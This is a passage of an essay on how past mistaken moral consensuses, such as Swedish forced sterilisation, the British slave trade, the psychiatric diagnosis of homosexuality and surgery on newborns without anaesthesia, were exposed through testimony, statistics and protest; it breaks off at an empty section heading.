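# How mistaken moral consensuses were exposed, and what AI does to the means of exposing them

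## What counts as a mistaken moral consensus, and what counts as exposing one

Between 1935 and 1975 Sweden recorded nearly 63,000 sterilisations under laws that parliament had passed with broad agreement, according to a government report to parliament, *Redogörelse för steriliseringsfrågan i Sverige åren 1935–1975 och regeringens åtgärder* (2001). By the report's count, about 27,000 of them involved compulsion, conditions close to compulsion, or signs of pressure. Parliament replaced the law in 1975. More than twenty years later the health minister, Margot Wallström, called the forced operations barbaric, as Armstrong reported in *Thousands of women sterilised in Sweden without consent* (1997).

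Many societies have agreed on practices that later generations judged gravely wrong. Examples include slavery, eugenic sterilisation (meant to stop people whom officials judged unfit from having children), lobotomy (cutting connections in the brain to treat mental illness) and surgery on infants without anaesthesia. People disagree about how these errors were exposed. Some credit the victims who spoke out, and others credit the people who counted the dead. Still others hold that courts and newspapers had to force the facts into public view, that a practice ends once something better replaces it, or that it ends as its supporters die.

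### The terms

A moral consensus is broad agreement among a society's public, professions and officials that a practice is right or required. It can have dissenters. A signal is a piece of evidence that the consensus is mistaken, such as a victim's account or a death rate, and a channel is the route by which a signal reaches people who can act on it. There are six to consider:

- Testimony: people whom a practice harmed, or who watched it, tell others what it did.
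- Statistics: someone counts the outcomes and compares them with what the defenders promised.
- Courts: a lawsuit forces an institution to hand over documents and answer questions.
- Reporting: journalists find and publish what an institution kept quiet.
- Turnover of generations: older people die, and younger people with other views take their place.
- Substitutes: another way appears of meeting the need that people thought the practice met.

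The last two are channels only in a loose sense, since neither a funeral nor a new drug provides evidence of wrongdoing. They belong on the list because they change who receives a signal and how hard it is to act on it. For example, a doctor who has only one treatment to offer has a strong motive to discount its death rate.

Abandonment is when a practice stops or nearly stops, whatever people say about it, and admission is when the responsible institution says publicly that the practice was wrong. The lag is the number of years from the first public signal to either event, and it depends heavily on which dates one picks. Suppose the first public signal in Sweden was the 1947 criticism by the parliamentary ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the authorities. The lag to abandonment is then 29 years if one counts to 1976, when the new law took effect, though compulsion had been declining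 since the 1950s. The lag to admission is 36 years if one counts to a compensation payment of 1983, which a government inquiry later treated as an official admission, or 50 years if one requires a minister's open condemnation.

A channel exposes an error when it brings a signal to people who can act, and they stop the practice or admit it was wrong because of that signal. A practice can also end without being exposed as wrong, as when officials drop it because it has become expensive or unfashionable.

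A large language model is a computer program that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to answer questions and follow instructions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. AI-mediated discourse is public discussion in which AI systems write, summarise or rank much of what people read, or answer their questions. Victims' accounts, death rates, court records and news stories reach most people in a selected and condensed form, so a change in how they are selected and condensed could make any of them more or less effective at exposing a mistaken consensus.

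### How to call a consensus mistaken

Readers of a list of past moral errors may suspect that people in the past were merely different from us, not mistaken. In *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, the writer Holden Karnofsky reports a version of this objection from readers, who asked why we should care how future generations judge us when they will hold plenty of views that differ from ours. The Swedish inquiry raised a similar concern when it warned against applying present values to past acts. It then asked what people forty or fifty years later would find wrong and incomprehensible in the Sweden of its own day.

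Pointing to wide agreement is of limited help. Almost everyone now condemns slavery, and *Vindicating Moral Progress?*, a piece on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, treats such agreement as good evidence, though further argument can still overturn it. People disagree more on other matters. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, 94 per cent of Swedes said that society should accept homosexuality, against 7 per cent of Nigerians. One response is to call the change progress relative to one culture and not the other, but this leaves gay Nigerians bound by the opinion of the majority that threatens them. Another is to offer a theory of error, which explains how one side came to be mistaken. There are three ways to do that without assuming that present values are correct.

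Factual errors are the easiest to expose. A moral judgement that supports a practice usually includes a factual claim, which may be false on evidence the judgement's defenders would accept. One example is the judgement that homosexuality is wrong because it is unnatural. Homosexual behaviour is common among other animals, so it is not unnatural in any ordinary sense of the word. The claim that unnatural things are wrong is harder to refute with facts, but few people who assert it object to anaesthesia, which is also unnatural. Refuting a premise removes only one support for a practice, and its defenders may find another.

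A consensus can also fail by its defenders' own aims. If the defenders of a treatment promised recovery and their patients got worse, we can call the treatment a failure without applying a later standard. The same is true when institutions break their own rules. In 1947, the Swedish ombudsman complained that officials were ignoring the consent required by the sterilisation law. But this test misses practices that achieve vile aims, such as an empire's successful campaign to enslave its neighbours.

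For those cases the useful question is whether the consensus survived only by excluding the people it affected. Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, argue that moral judgements are more reliable when people have good factual information, including about the consequences of obeying a norm, know of alternatives and earlier revisions, and deliberate without shutting out other points of view. Extreme inequality damages all of these conditions. They illustrate this with a letter, quoted by Alexis de Tocqueville, from an aristocratic woman in pre-revolutionary France to her daughter. She writes as a fond grandmother, then mentions with approval that the authorities have punished her neighbours for a tax protest by breaking its leader on the wheel and hanging thirteen others.

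Exclusion can also create the conditions that seem to justify it. Buchanan and Powell point out that where a society bars women or people of colour from all but the most basic schooling, everyday experience will seem to confirm that they have little capacity for more. A consensus that excludes people could still be true, but the agreement is weak evidence for it, because the people left out had the most to say against it.

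These tests still depend on some values: consistency, honesty about facts, and giving some weight to an affected person's objection. Someone who rejects the last value can also reject the third test. But these values commit a person to much less than the whole of present-day morality does, and many defenders of practices now condemned claimed to hold at least the first two.

### Judging the process of change

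In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson proposes to evaluate how a society changed its norms, because anyone who judged only the result would be assuming that their own moral views were correct. If people changed their norms through learning or discovery, that is a reason to think the change was progress. She names two such processes, bias reduction and experiments in living.

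For the first, Anderson compares moral inquiry to medicine in *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), an interview with the Prindle Institute. A trial in which neither doctor nor patient knows who received the placebo removes one well-known way of fooling oneself, without settling in advance whether the drug works. Moral inquiry also has a well-known distortion, because the people with the power to impose rules tend to be the people who gain from them. Techniques that counteract this, such as protest that the powerful cannot avoid, should make the resulting conclusions more reliable, though Anderson adds that those conclusions may still be false.

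In an experiment in living, people start from the principles they have, try a different arrangement, and find out whether everyone who lives under it can accept the consequences. Anderson distrusts the alternative, in which a philosopher consults intuitions about imaginary cases. She argues that this only simulates deliberation, and that even real deliberation about decisions people take seriously often ends in regret. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, holds that experiments in living are more likely to correct systematic bias when all the affected parties help to design and interpret them. Her evidence comes from the abolition of slavery.

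Anderson's proposal is still circular, though less so. She learns which processes to trust partly by studying abolition, and abolition serves as a model of progress because everyone already agrees that slavery was wrong. But the proposal isn't empty, because there are also independent reasons to trust its methods. For example, we can know that people judge badly in their own cause without having a view on slavery.

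In an argument discussed on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Nicholas Smyth looks at the conditions under which people form their judgements. Material security, education and connection to fellow citizens predict a country's support for free choice, equal opportunity and tolerance better than its religion or region does. Smyth reasons that insecurity, poor schooling and isolation would be bad conditions for doing mathematics, so it would be odd if they were good ones for moral judgement. He may be right, but eugenics is a difficult case for this argument. Sterilisation laws came first in the United States, with Indiana in 1907, and then in the Nordic countries and Germany in the 1930s, all places where schooling was widespread.

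People who do not complain pose a harder problem. Philip Kitcher, another pragmatist philosopher, describes an ideal moral conversation in which everyone potentially affected takes part, with the best available facts, in mutual sympathy and as equals. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) tests this model against what Kitcher calls false consciousness, in which people come to accept the limits their society sets on them. Under a thorough enough patriarchy, women do not protest, so sympathetic men infer that nothing is wrong and nobody raises the issue. Kitcher proposes that societies periodically review their restrictions even when nobody has challenged them. That may help with adults, but an infant on an operating table cannot join even a well-run conversation, so someone else has to point out that something is wrong.

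### Williams's argument about the present

Evan Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that liberal Western societies, and the United States in particular, are probably committing a moral catastrophe now. He defines this as serious wrongdoing (closer to death or slavery than to insult) that happens on a large scale and for which many people share some blame, including those who bought the resulting products or failed to object.

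His first argument is inductive. Nearly every known society has had horrific blind spots, and many of the people responsible thought well of themselves. The Romans took pride in having abolished human sacrifice while they crucified people and owned slaves. A generation that believes it has got everything right is making a claim hundreds of earlier generations could have made. Williams also expects moral improvement to be gradual, so a generation free of serious error would probably have been raised by people who had only a few errors left. His own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted.

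The second argument is disjunctive, and it works even for readers who reject the induction. A society can be wrong about who has moral standing, what harms people, how to punish, and what it owes the distant poor or the unborn, and on many of these questions it can err in either direction. Suppose someone is 95 per cent confident, on each of fifteen independent issues, that current practice is not catastrophic. Their confidence that none of the fifteen is catastrophic should then be 0.95 to the fifteenth power, or about 46 per cent, so they should think it more likely than not that at least one is.

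Williams regards this figure as conservative, because the true list is longer and some of the errors exclude each other. For example, a society cannot punish the same crimes both too harshly and too leniently. If all fifteen errors excluded each other, the chance of at least one would rise from 54 to 75 per cent. But if the errors tend to occur together because they share a source, the chance falls, and it is only 5 per cent if all fifteen always occur together. The argument therefore needs the errors to be largely unrelated. That seems a fair assumption for prison sentences and the moral standing of pigs, but less so for issues that all depend on how much a society owes to strangers.

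Williams himself names the main objection, which is that there may be no moral facts for a society to get wrong. A relativist or non-realist can dismiss all fifteen possibilities on that ground, and Williams, who writes for fellow realists, does not try to refute the position at length. The objection only partly weakens his argument, because a non-realist can still find that a practice rests on false beliefs about pain, defeats its own purpose, or depends on nobody asking those who bear it, and history supports an induction about those failings too. In *Moral Teleology*, Sauer defends moral progress while denying that it requires mind-independent moral facts. His book also challenges the inductive argument, however. If social change tends towards improvement because institutions store what earlier generations learned, then a modern society is better placed than Rome was. That is a reason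 to lower the estimated chance that modern society is mistaken, but hardly to set it at zero, and Sauer expects no final state of perfection.

If Williams is even roughly right, guarding against each suspected error separately will not be enough, because the precautions conflict and some of the errors concern questions nobody has raised yet. He recommends improving a society's ability to recognise its mistakes and keeping it flexible enough to correct them. As an example of the opposite, he gives the Corwin Amendment, which the US Congress passed in 1861. If the states had ratified it, it would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and blocked later amendments on the subject. Ratifying it would have been an attempt at lock-in, a state in which present values become very hard to revise.

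### Errors that nobody has exposed

The errors that nobody has raised are also a problem for historians, who can study only the mistaken consensuses that some channel eventually exposed. They therefore cannot say what share of mistaken consensuses come to light.

The gap also distorts comparisons between channels. Errors whose victims could write, sue or march are more likely to enter the sample, which will make testimony look more dependable than it is. Sauer notes a similar bias in the evidence about past well-being, since for much of history only the wealthiest could leave a record. The self-confirming discrimination that Buchanan and Powell describe and the silence that Kitcher worries about both contribute to this bias in the sample, because a practice is less likely to appear among the cases if it suppresses more of the evidence against it.

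The lags measured in real cases are also likely to be too short, because the slowest corrections have not happened yet. Suppose a hundred errors begin in the same year and the first public signal of each appears immediately. People abandon fifty of the practices after 30 years and the other fifty after 300. A historian who looks back after a century finds only the first fifty, all with a lag of 30 years, and cannot tell that the average lag for all hundred is 165 years.

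This problem can't be fully solved, but some comparisons suffer less from it than others. Researchers can examine a known case to see which signal came first, how long it was ignored, and which channels failed before one succeeded. They can compare places that dropped the same practice at different times. They can also study false alarms, which are signals of grave wrong that people believed and acted on but that proved unfounded. These matter because a channel that produces accusations whether or not a wrong exists deserves little credit for the true ones.

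## The view that those harmed expose the error

Someone who lives under a harmful practice learns things about it that its defenders never have to learn. A merchant in eighteenth-century Liverpool could know the price of every person in a ship's hold without knowing what the hold was like after a month at sea. The defenders also have reason to look away, because they profit from the practice or would have to blame themselves for it. The strongest version of this view adds that a rule usually depends on the claim that everyone concerned can live with it, and that people refute this claim when they say they do not accept the rule and act accordingly.

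### Anderson's argument from slavery

Anderson's case for testimony builds on her point that power biases moral judgement. She argues that powerful people bend facts or principles to fit what they want, often without noticing. Tam recounts one of her examples in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*. Nicolas de Condorcet, a philosopher of the French Enlightenment, accepted that slavery violated human rights but wanted to end it gradually because he imagined that freed people would form mobs and take revenge. He also imagined that their former masters, despite their rapes and murders, could teach them to use freedom responsibly.

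Condorcet demanded immediate equal rights for women. Anderson told the Prindle Institute that his plan for emancipation, by contrast, would have left most people then being born into slavery to work unpaid for decades. She takes the difference as a sign of bias. Even if his reason was that emancipation, unlike votes for women, threatened planters with bankruptcy, he was still counting people unequally by letting a planter's losses outweigh decades of a slave's life.

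Argument did little to correct such biases, according to Anderson (2015) in *Moral bias and corrective practices*. American abolitionists appealed to the Golden Rule (treat others as you would want them to treat you) and to the equality of all people before God, but these appeals largely failed because the two sides disagreed about how the principles applied. A slaveholder could answer that a convict would like the judge to release him, and that nobody thinks the Golden Rule obliges the judge to do so. Asking the slaveholder to imagine himself a slave didn't help, since he could imagine wanting a kind master. Many philosophers adjust principles and particular judgements until they fit together, but this method didn't clearly favour abolition either, because white abolitionists shared many of their opponents' racist premises.

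In Anderson's view, the correction came from contention, in which people complain about a rule, demand that it change, and disrupt its ordinary working so that the powerful cannot carry on as usual. Contention also provides information. Slavery's defenders claimed at length that slaves were happier than the wage workers of the North. Anderson replies that slaves steadily escaped north, while there was no similar flow of free workers going south to become slaves. That pattern would be very hard to explain if the defenders had been right. Black soldiers' service in war also undermined the claim that black people were unfit for freedom.

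The powerful can explain away the conduct of the people they harm, as well as their words. In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a physician in Louisiana, proposed that slaves who ran away suffered from a mental illness he called drapetomania. This helps explain why Anderson puts so much weight on disruption. She says Southern segregationists would happily have talked for ever, but boycotts, strikes and blocked streets hurt their interests.

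Critics object that Anderson derives a law of history from the end of slavery in one country. This is truer of her 2015 paper than of her work as a whole. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson compares Haiti, Jamaica and the United States after emancipation, and finds that in each, freed people who contested the terms of their labour won more freedom than they would have had under many white abolitionists' principles. White observers thought freed people refused to work long hours because they were lazy, but they were growing their own food, recovering from injuries and spending time with their families. But all three cases concern slavery, and people numerous enough to resist it. They support the claim that the participation of those harmed can correct a bias, but not the stronger claim that nothing else can.

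Anderson also accepts that protest does not inherently tend towards truth. In Anderson (2014), *Interview by Simon Cushing*, she credits British abolitionists with inventing the social movement, with its local chapters, petitions, slogans and book tours. When Cushing remarks that the National Rifle Association uses the same methods, she agrees that movements are not inherently progressive. She suggests asking whether a movement speaks truth to power, but that is of limited help to someone who does not yet know which side has the truth.

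### Being believed and being understood

Philip Kitcher thinks societies should listen to complaints before people have to resort to disruptive protest. In *A method for moral progress*, Kitcher (2022) draws on abolition, wider opportunities for women and the growing acceptance of same-sex love, and asks how such changes could depend less on chance and involve less bloodshed. He calls it a problem of exclusion when a society ignores the complaints of the people it oppresses.

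Kitcher's remedy starts from resentment. According to the principles listed in Kellogg (2022), a review of his *Moral Progress*, a situation is provisionally a moral problem if a person or group resents that accepted morality permits it. If the problem is urgent, representatives of those affected discuss it in Kitcher's ideal conversation. A change counts as progress if it would survive an indefinite series of such conversations.

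When officials in St Louis refused to register Virginia Minor as a voter in 1872, she appealed to the Supreme Court, where nine men ruled against her. Kitcher treats the failure to converse with the suffragists as a correctable error. A commentator in his book replies that much moral progress has come from dominated people eventually seizing some power. Kellogg finds both accounts incomplete because neither explains how people's settled preferences change. He points out that women's entry into the workforce towards the end of the First World War undercut the argument that they were too fragile to vote. If he is right, testimony may persuade people only after their own experience has made it easier to believe.

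A complaint can also be heard but not believed. The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker too little credibility. *Testimonial Injustice* (Fricker, 2007) takes an example from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Marge Sherwood correctly suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered her fiancé, but the fiancé's father dismisses the idea, perhaps kindly, as female intuition. Fricker adds that a stereotype can silence someone even if neither party consciously believes it.

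Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people cannot make an important experience understood, partly because their group has had too little say in forming the concepts their society shares. Carmita Wood, a black single mother, left her job at Cornell University in 1974 because a professor kept touching her. When an official asked why she had quit, she could say only that her reasons were personal, and the state refused her unemployment benefits. The following year she told her story to a women's group, where every member had had a similar experience, and together they decided to call it sexual harassment.

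*Transparency Politics and Its Limits* (Clanchy 2023) retells this case and notes a dispute about it. Fricker claims that Wood could not make sense of the experience even to herself, which is hard to reconcile with Wood's decision to take it to a feminist group. But few people dispute that Wood lacked a concept the official would have understood. The women compared their accounts and so produced a signal that none of them could have produced alone.

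### The British campaign against slavery

In May 1787 twelve men, most of them Quakers, founded a society in London to abolish the slave trade. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed an act to end slavery in most of the empire. Historians dispute how far economic interests explain those votes, but the campaign changed the evidence available to Parliament and the public.

Thomas Clarkson, a founder of the society who was then in his twenties, did much of this work. He travelled to Bristol and Liverpool to interview seamen. Many were afraid to repeat in public what they told him because they depended on shipowners for work. Alexander Falconbridge, a surgeon who had sailed on slave ships, agreed to testify and published his own account in 1788. In Liverpool, Clarkson bought handcuffs, thumbscrews and an instrument for forcing open the mouths of captives who refused to eat.

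He also went through the muster rolls, which recorded what became of each crew. By his count, of 5,000 sailors on slaving voyages in 1786, 1,130 died and only 2,320 came home with their ships. Most of the others had deserted or left their ships in the West Indies. Defenders of the trade had praised it for training seamen for the navy, and Clarkson could now answer them from the ships' records. The figures were effective partly because Parliament already regarded the death of a British sailor as a loss.

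Quobna Ottobah Cugoano could describe from experience what the slave trade did to its captives. According to Gloucestershire County Council, kidnappers seized him at the age of 13 in what is now Ghana and traded him for cloth, lead and a gun. After working on plantations in Grenada, he reached England and became free. The council calls his 1787 book the first directly abolitionist publication in English by an African. While the London society was asking only for an end to the trade, Cugoano demanded immediate freedom for the enslaved and, as the London Museum's *Ottobah Cugoano* notes, punishment for those who had kept or traded them. He addressed the first edition to "the inhabitants of Great Britain", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ottobah Cugoano*, and told them that they shared the guilt.

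Olsthoorn (2025), in *After Abolition*, finds two central wrongs in Cugoano's account: slavery robs people of their natural rights, and it denies that they are human. His example of the second is the slave ship *Zong*. In 1781 its captain had 132 sick captives thrown into the sea to collect the insurance, and the defence was that slaves should count the same as horses. A reader who objected only to cruelty might have settled for kinder captains, but on Cugoano's argument even a kind captain robbed captives of their natural rights. Cugoano's own experience did not lead him to oppose all bondage. He accepted enslavement as a punishment for grave crimes, and he proposed that freed people keep working for their former owners until they had served seven years in total.

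Olaudah Equiano's *Interesting Narrative* (1789) told the story of his life and went through nine editions before he died. Sailors could report what they had seen from the deck, while Equiano described the stench below it and a boy's fear that the white men meant to eat him. The book itself was also evidence against slavery's defenders, who would have called its author unfit for freedom. The scholar Vincent Carretta later found a baptismal record and a naval muster roll that give Equiano's birthplace as South Carolina. If those documents are correct, he must have based the African chapters and his account of the voyage on what other people told him. Historians still argue about where he was born, but his description of the hold agrees with Falconbridge's.

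By 1831 the dispute had moved to slavery itself, which planters said they were making gentler. *The History of Mary Prince*, the first account of a black woman's life in slavery to appear in Britain, contradicted them. Prince, who came from Bermuda, described floggings by several owners and long days standing in the salt ponds of the Turks Islands, where the brine caused boils on her legs. She also insisted that slaves wanted to be free, despite what visitors to the colonies reported.

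Prince dictated the book to Susanna Strickland, and Thomas Pringle, the secretary of the Anti-Slavery Society, edited it. He later added a letter in which his wife confirmed that floggings had scarred Prince's back. The letter illustrates what Fricker means by a credibility deficit, since readers wanted a white woman to vouch for what a black woman had already told them. When Prince's owner sued Pringle for libel in 1833, Pringle lost because he could not produce witnesses from the West Indies.

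The British public may already have known that slavery was wrong, which would make all this matter less. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown, who wrote a history of the abolition movement's origins, reports that many people who learned about the slave trade were shocked and horrified, and then did nothing. In the 1770s British and American writers blamed each other for slavery, which suggests that they already thought it was wrong. Brown thinks the campaign made visible "what everybody knew but didn't want to think about". For example, it circulated a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* with 454 people packed into the hold, and Clarkson recalled that the print immediately horrified people who saw it.

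Tam goes further and argues that Anderson misdescribes the British case. Most of the abolition movement's founders, petitioners and sugar boycotters were white Britons, and black abolitionists such as Cugoano and Equiano were a small minority. In Parliament, the trade's defenders mostly avoided the moral question and talked about economic interests. On Tam's account, the obstacle was a social norm that made people feel bound to go along with the trade because their fellow Britons had accepted it, and campaigners freed them from that norm by appealing to national honour.

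Anderson's example is John Newton, a former slave-ship captain. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, Newton had no scruples about the slave trade until abolitionists began to challenge it seriously. Tam replies that Newton may have changed his mind before the movement began and only found the courage to say so in print in 1788.

Brown and Tam give good reasons to doubt that testimony was enough, but they do not establish that the campaign could have succeeded without it. Someone can think slavery wrong and still believe that the slave trade trains sailors, that the ships are tolerable and that the slaves are content. The campaign's witnesses challenged each of those beliefs, but similar evidence had been in print for years before anyone organised a movement to use it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Brown said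 that ideals could not end slavery until important people also saw some benefit in ending it. He credits the American Revolution with creating the conditions for a movement, because it gave politicians on each side a reason to accuse the other.

Brown adds that the abolitionists took little interest in what enslaved people wanted for themselves, and that none of them thought freed people should be fully equal. So the campaign fits Anderson's claim that victims must take part as equals less well than it fits the claim that they supply evidence. The enslaved did resist where they could, though they might lose an arm or an ear for disobeying. Tens of thousands rebelled in Jamaica at the end of 1831, which added to the pressure on Parliament before the vote of 1833.

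### The psychiatrists' vote on homosexuality

In 1973 gay people directly confronted the American Psychiatric Association, which had harmed them by listing homosexuality as a mental disorder since the first edition of its diagnostic manual in 1952. Psychiatrists knew gay people mainly as patients, many of whom had come because they were unhappy or because a court had sent them.

The psychologist Evelyn Hooker began her research on homosexuality after Sam From, a gay former student, urged her to study men like him and his friends. For her 1957 paper she recruited 30 homosexual and 30 heterosexual men, none of them in therapy, and matched them in pairs by age, education and IQ. Each man took personality tests, including the Rorschach test, in which people say what they see in inkblots. Hooker gave the results to expert judges without telling them which men were homosexual. The judges rated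 about two-thirds of each group as average or better in psychological adjustment. When she showed them each pair's Rorschach results and asked which man was homosexual, they did no better than chance.

A sample of 30 gay men could test the claim that homosexuality is itself an illness, because if it were, all 30 would have been ill and a skilled clinician should have noticed. The men were chosen because they were not in treatment, so the sample could not show how common mental illness was among gay men generally. Clinicians of the time trusted the Rorschach test and used it to detect homosexuality, so the diagnosis had failed by its defenders' own methods, even though many psychologists now doubt that the test measures much.

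The association kept the diagnosis in its 1968 edition anyway. Gay activists began disrupting its annual meetings in 1970. In 1971 Frank Kameny, an astronomer who had lost his government job because he was gay, took the microphone and declared war on psychiatry. The next year the association gave the activists a panel. Barbara Gittings, one of the organisers, wanted a gay psychiatrist to speak on it, and only John Fryer agreed, on condition that nobody could recognise him. He appeared as Dr H. Anonymous in a rubber mask, a wig and an oversized dinner jacket, and spoke through a microphone that distorted his voice.

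"I am a homosexual. I am a psychiatrist," Fryer told them. He described a career spent hiding his sexuality from colleagues, and he had lost one training post for being gay. His audience had heard from gay patients and gay protesters, but not from a gay colleague whose competence they had no reason to doubt. His mask supported his point, because the diagnosis had made it dangerous for a working gay psychiatrist to show his face.

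Robert Spitzer, a member of the committee responsible for the manual's terminology, met some of the protesters and arranged a debate for the 1973 meeting. He later argued that a condition is a disorder only if it regularly causes distress or impairs a person's ability to function, and that homosexuality by itself did neither. In December the trustees voted to remove homosexuality from the manual, though they kept a narrower diagnosis for people in conflict with their orientation. Opponents forced a referendum, and in April 1974 the members upheld the decision by 5,854 votes to 3,810.

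The losing side complained that the association had settled a scientific question by ballot, under pressure from activists. Activists did pressure the association, and they continued to do so during the referendum. The National Gay Task Force paid for a letter urging members to uphold the decision, and nothing in the letter showed who had paid for it. But the opponents themselves had asked for the ballot, and the original diagnosis rested on little more than clinical opinion about people who had become patients.

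The order of events suggests that neither the study nor the protests would have been enough alone. Hooker's paper had been in print for eleven years when the association reprinted the diagnosis, and the trustees dropped it less than four years after the first disruption. But without studies like hers, Spitzer would have had much less evidence to persuade colleagues who distrusted the protesters. Attitudes to sex were also changing quickly outside psychiatry, so the protests don't fully explain the timing.

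In the interview with Cushing, Anderson attributes the later change in public opinion largely to gay people who came out to relatives, neighbours and colleagues who already trusted them. Such testimony partly avoids Fricker's problem, because the hearer has judged the speaker's character before the prejudice can interfere. But it depends on people being willing to risk coming out. In 1986, the Supreme Court justice Lewis Powell cast a deciding vote to uphold a law against gay sex. He told a gay clerk who had never come out to him that he did not know any gay people.

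### Those who cannot testify

Infants and animals cannot organise a boycott or write a memoir. Critics of Anderson point out that if progress required mass resistance by the victims, there could be no laws to protect children and animals. This objection defeats the claim that the victims must correct the error themselves, but not the weaker claim that somebody must bring the victims' experience to the people in charge. Jill Lawson did this in the 1980s after surgeons operated on her premature son without anaesthesia.

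Kitcher also relies on representatives. In Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*, he says that discussions of global warming should include the perspectives of future generations, which requires moral imagination. Condorcet also used imagination, and it led him to propose decades of further slavery, although the enslaved people could have told him their views. When white allies offered pity and protection, Black abolitionists corrected them by demanding full political and legal rights, but a calf or a newborn cannot correct its advocates.

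Anderson's evidence from runaways suggests that conduct can partly substitute for spoken testimony. An animal that struggles to escape, or an infant that screams and pulls away from a blade, gives some evidence of what is happening to it. But observers have to interpret this behaviour, and they may have reasons to call it something else, as Cartwright did with runaways.

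## The view that counting outcomes exposes the error

In the 1980s, anaesthetists gave many newborns undergoing surgery a drug that paralysed their muscles, so the babies could not scream or pull away. A blood sample could still show how their bodies were responding to the surgery. Measurement can provide evidence about people who cannot complain or whose complaints nobody believes.

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that such evidence should matter to morality because many moral errors rest on false factual beliefs. A surgeon who thinks it wrong to hurt a child may still operate on one without anaesthesia if he believes the child feels no pain. Learning that the child does feel pain would correct his error without changing his moral principles.

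Buchanan and Powell argue that people narrow their moral concern when outsiders seem to carry disease, threaten violence or live at others' expense, and that propaganda can create this impression where no threat exists. Eugenicists, for example, described disabled people as a burden that would overwhelm the nation. A reliable count of the harm a group actually does should then weaken the case for treating it harshly. Buchanan and Powell don't think facts are enough, however, and they also give weight to material security and inclusive institutions.

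### What a comparison group adds

To answer the claim that the slave trade trained seamen, Thomas Clarkson counted the seamen who died in it. A count alone is less useful when the people counted were already in danger. Suppose that 20 of every 100 premature babies die after an operation without anaesthesia. Their surgeon can say that the babies were very ill, and that an anaesthetic would have slowed their hearts and killed 30 in every 100.

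A comparison group tests that reply. If another 100 babies have the same operation with an anaesthetic and 10 die, the surgeon's prediction looks wrong. He can still object that the anaesthetists picked the strongest babies. Researchers deal with this by assigning the anaesthetic at random, which tends to spread strong and weak babies evenly between the groups. Without a comparison group, a hospital could count the patients it discharged after lobotomy and credit the operation with recoveries that might have happened anyway.

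### Surgery on infants without anaesthesia

Doctors had several reasons, some of them respectable, for operating on newborns with little or no anaesthesia. *Pain and Its Effects in the Human Neonate and Fetus* (Anand and Hickey, 1988), a review first published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1987, traces the belief that newborns might not feel pain to early studies of their nervous systems. Researchers pricked babies with pins and reported a vague movement of the whole body, where an older child would have pulled the limb away. They concluded that the cerebral cortex played no part in the response. Others pointed out that a newborn's nerves have not finished growing myelin, the fatty coating that speeds up signals. Doctors also said that babies would not remember the pain, and some argued that a high pain threshold would help a baby through birth.

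They were also afraid of the drugs. Donald Tyler, an anaesthesiologist in Seattle, explains in *Pain in the Neonate* (1988) that halothane, a common anaesthetic gas, depresses the heart more in newborns than in older patients. Opioids can dangerously slow a newborn's breathing because its liver and kidneys take longer to clear them. This fear had some basis. At Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, 131 of the 933 newborns in surgical intensive care between 1980 and 1984 received opioids after surgery. According to *The use of opioids in neonates* (1987), four babies could not come off the ventilator at first because the drugs had depressed their breathing.

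Some anaesthetists therefore used only a muscle relaxant, which kept the baby still for the surgeon but did not relieve the pain. Others used the Liverpool technique, which added nitrous oxide. Nitrous oxide relieves pain but cannot produce complete anaesthesia by itself, and about half of adults who have an operation this way remember something of it. *Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia* (Yuki, Matsunami and colleagues, 2017) cites a report from the 1980s on newborns who had surgery to tie off the ductus arteriosus, a blood vessel near the heart that normally closes after birth. Of these babies, 77 per cent received a muscle relaxant either alone or with nitrous oxide.

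Kanwaljeet Anand took blood from 29 newborns before and after surgery, and again 6, 12 and 24 hours later. His doctoral thesis, *Metabolic and endocrine effects of surgery and anaesthesia in the human newborn infant* (Anand, 1985), reports that their hormonal and metabolic changes were larger than those of adults but ended much sooner. These measurements could not show whether better anaesthesia would help, so he ran three randomised trials.

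The best-known one involved 16 premature babies who needed the operation on the ductus arteriosus. All of them received nitrous oxide and a muscle relaxant. Eight, chosen at random, also received fentanyl, a powerful opioid, at 10 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. Anand and two colleagues published the results in the *Lancet* in 1987, and *Anesthesiology* later reprinted their abstract in *Discovering Pain in Newborn Infants* (2019). The babies without fentanyl had much larger rises in blood sugar and in adrenaline, noradrenaline and other stress hormones. Their urine contained more of a substance that the body releases as it breaks down muscle, and still did on the second and third days. They also had more circulatory and metabolic complications and needed more help from a ventilator.

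Sixteen babies is a very small sample. If four had died, chance alone would have put all four deaths in the same group one time in thirteen, so even four deaths in the group without fentanyl would not have been strong evidence against withholding it. The hormone results were more informative because every baby supplied several measurements and the differences between the groups were large. The findings on complications deserve less confidence, though Anand's other trials had similar results. In the largest, he gave halothane to some of 36 newborns having various operations, and those who went without it had more complications, including stomach bleeding and irregular heartbeats.

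None of this proves that the babies felt pain. Stress hormones can rise in someone who is unconscious, and a researcher warns in Scientific American's *The Mystery of How Babies Experience Pain* that even brain recordings capture the sensory side of pain but not the emotional side. But Anand's trial did not depend on that question. Doctors had withheld strong anaesthetics to protect fragile babies, and the babies who went without them did worse, so the practice failed by its defenders' own aims.

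Anand and Hickey then went through the older arguments one at a time. They pointed out that adults also feel pain through nerve fibres with little or no myelin, and that a baby's signals have less distance to travel. They reported that the connections that carry sensation to the cortex form between 20 and 24 weeks of gestation. They answered the claim that babies forget by citing a randomised study of circumcision, in which 90 per cent of the circumcised babies behaved differently for more than 22 hours, compared with 16 per cent of the others. In a similar study, babies who had a local anaesthetic showed no such change.

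### Jill Lawson and the newspapers

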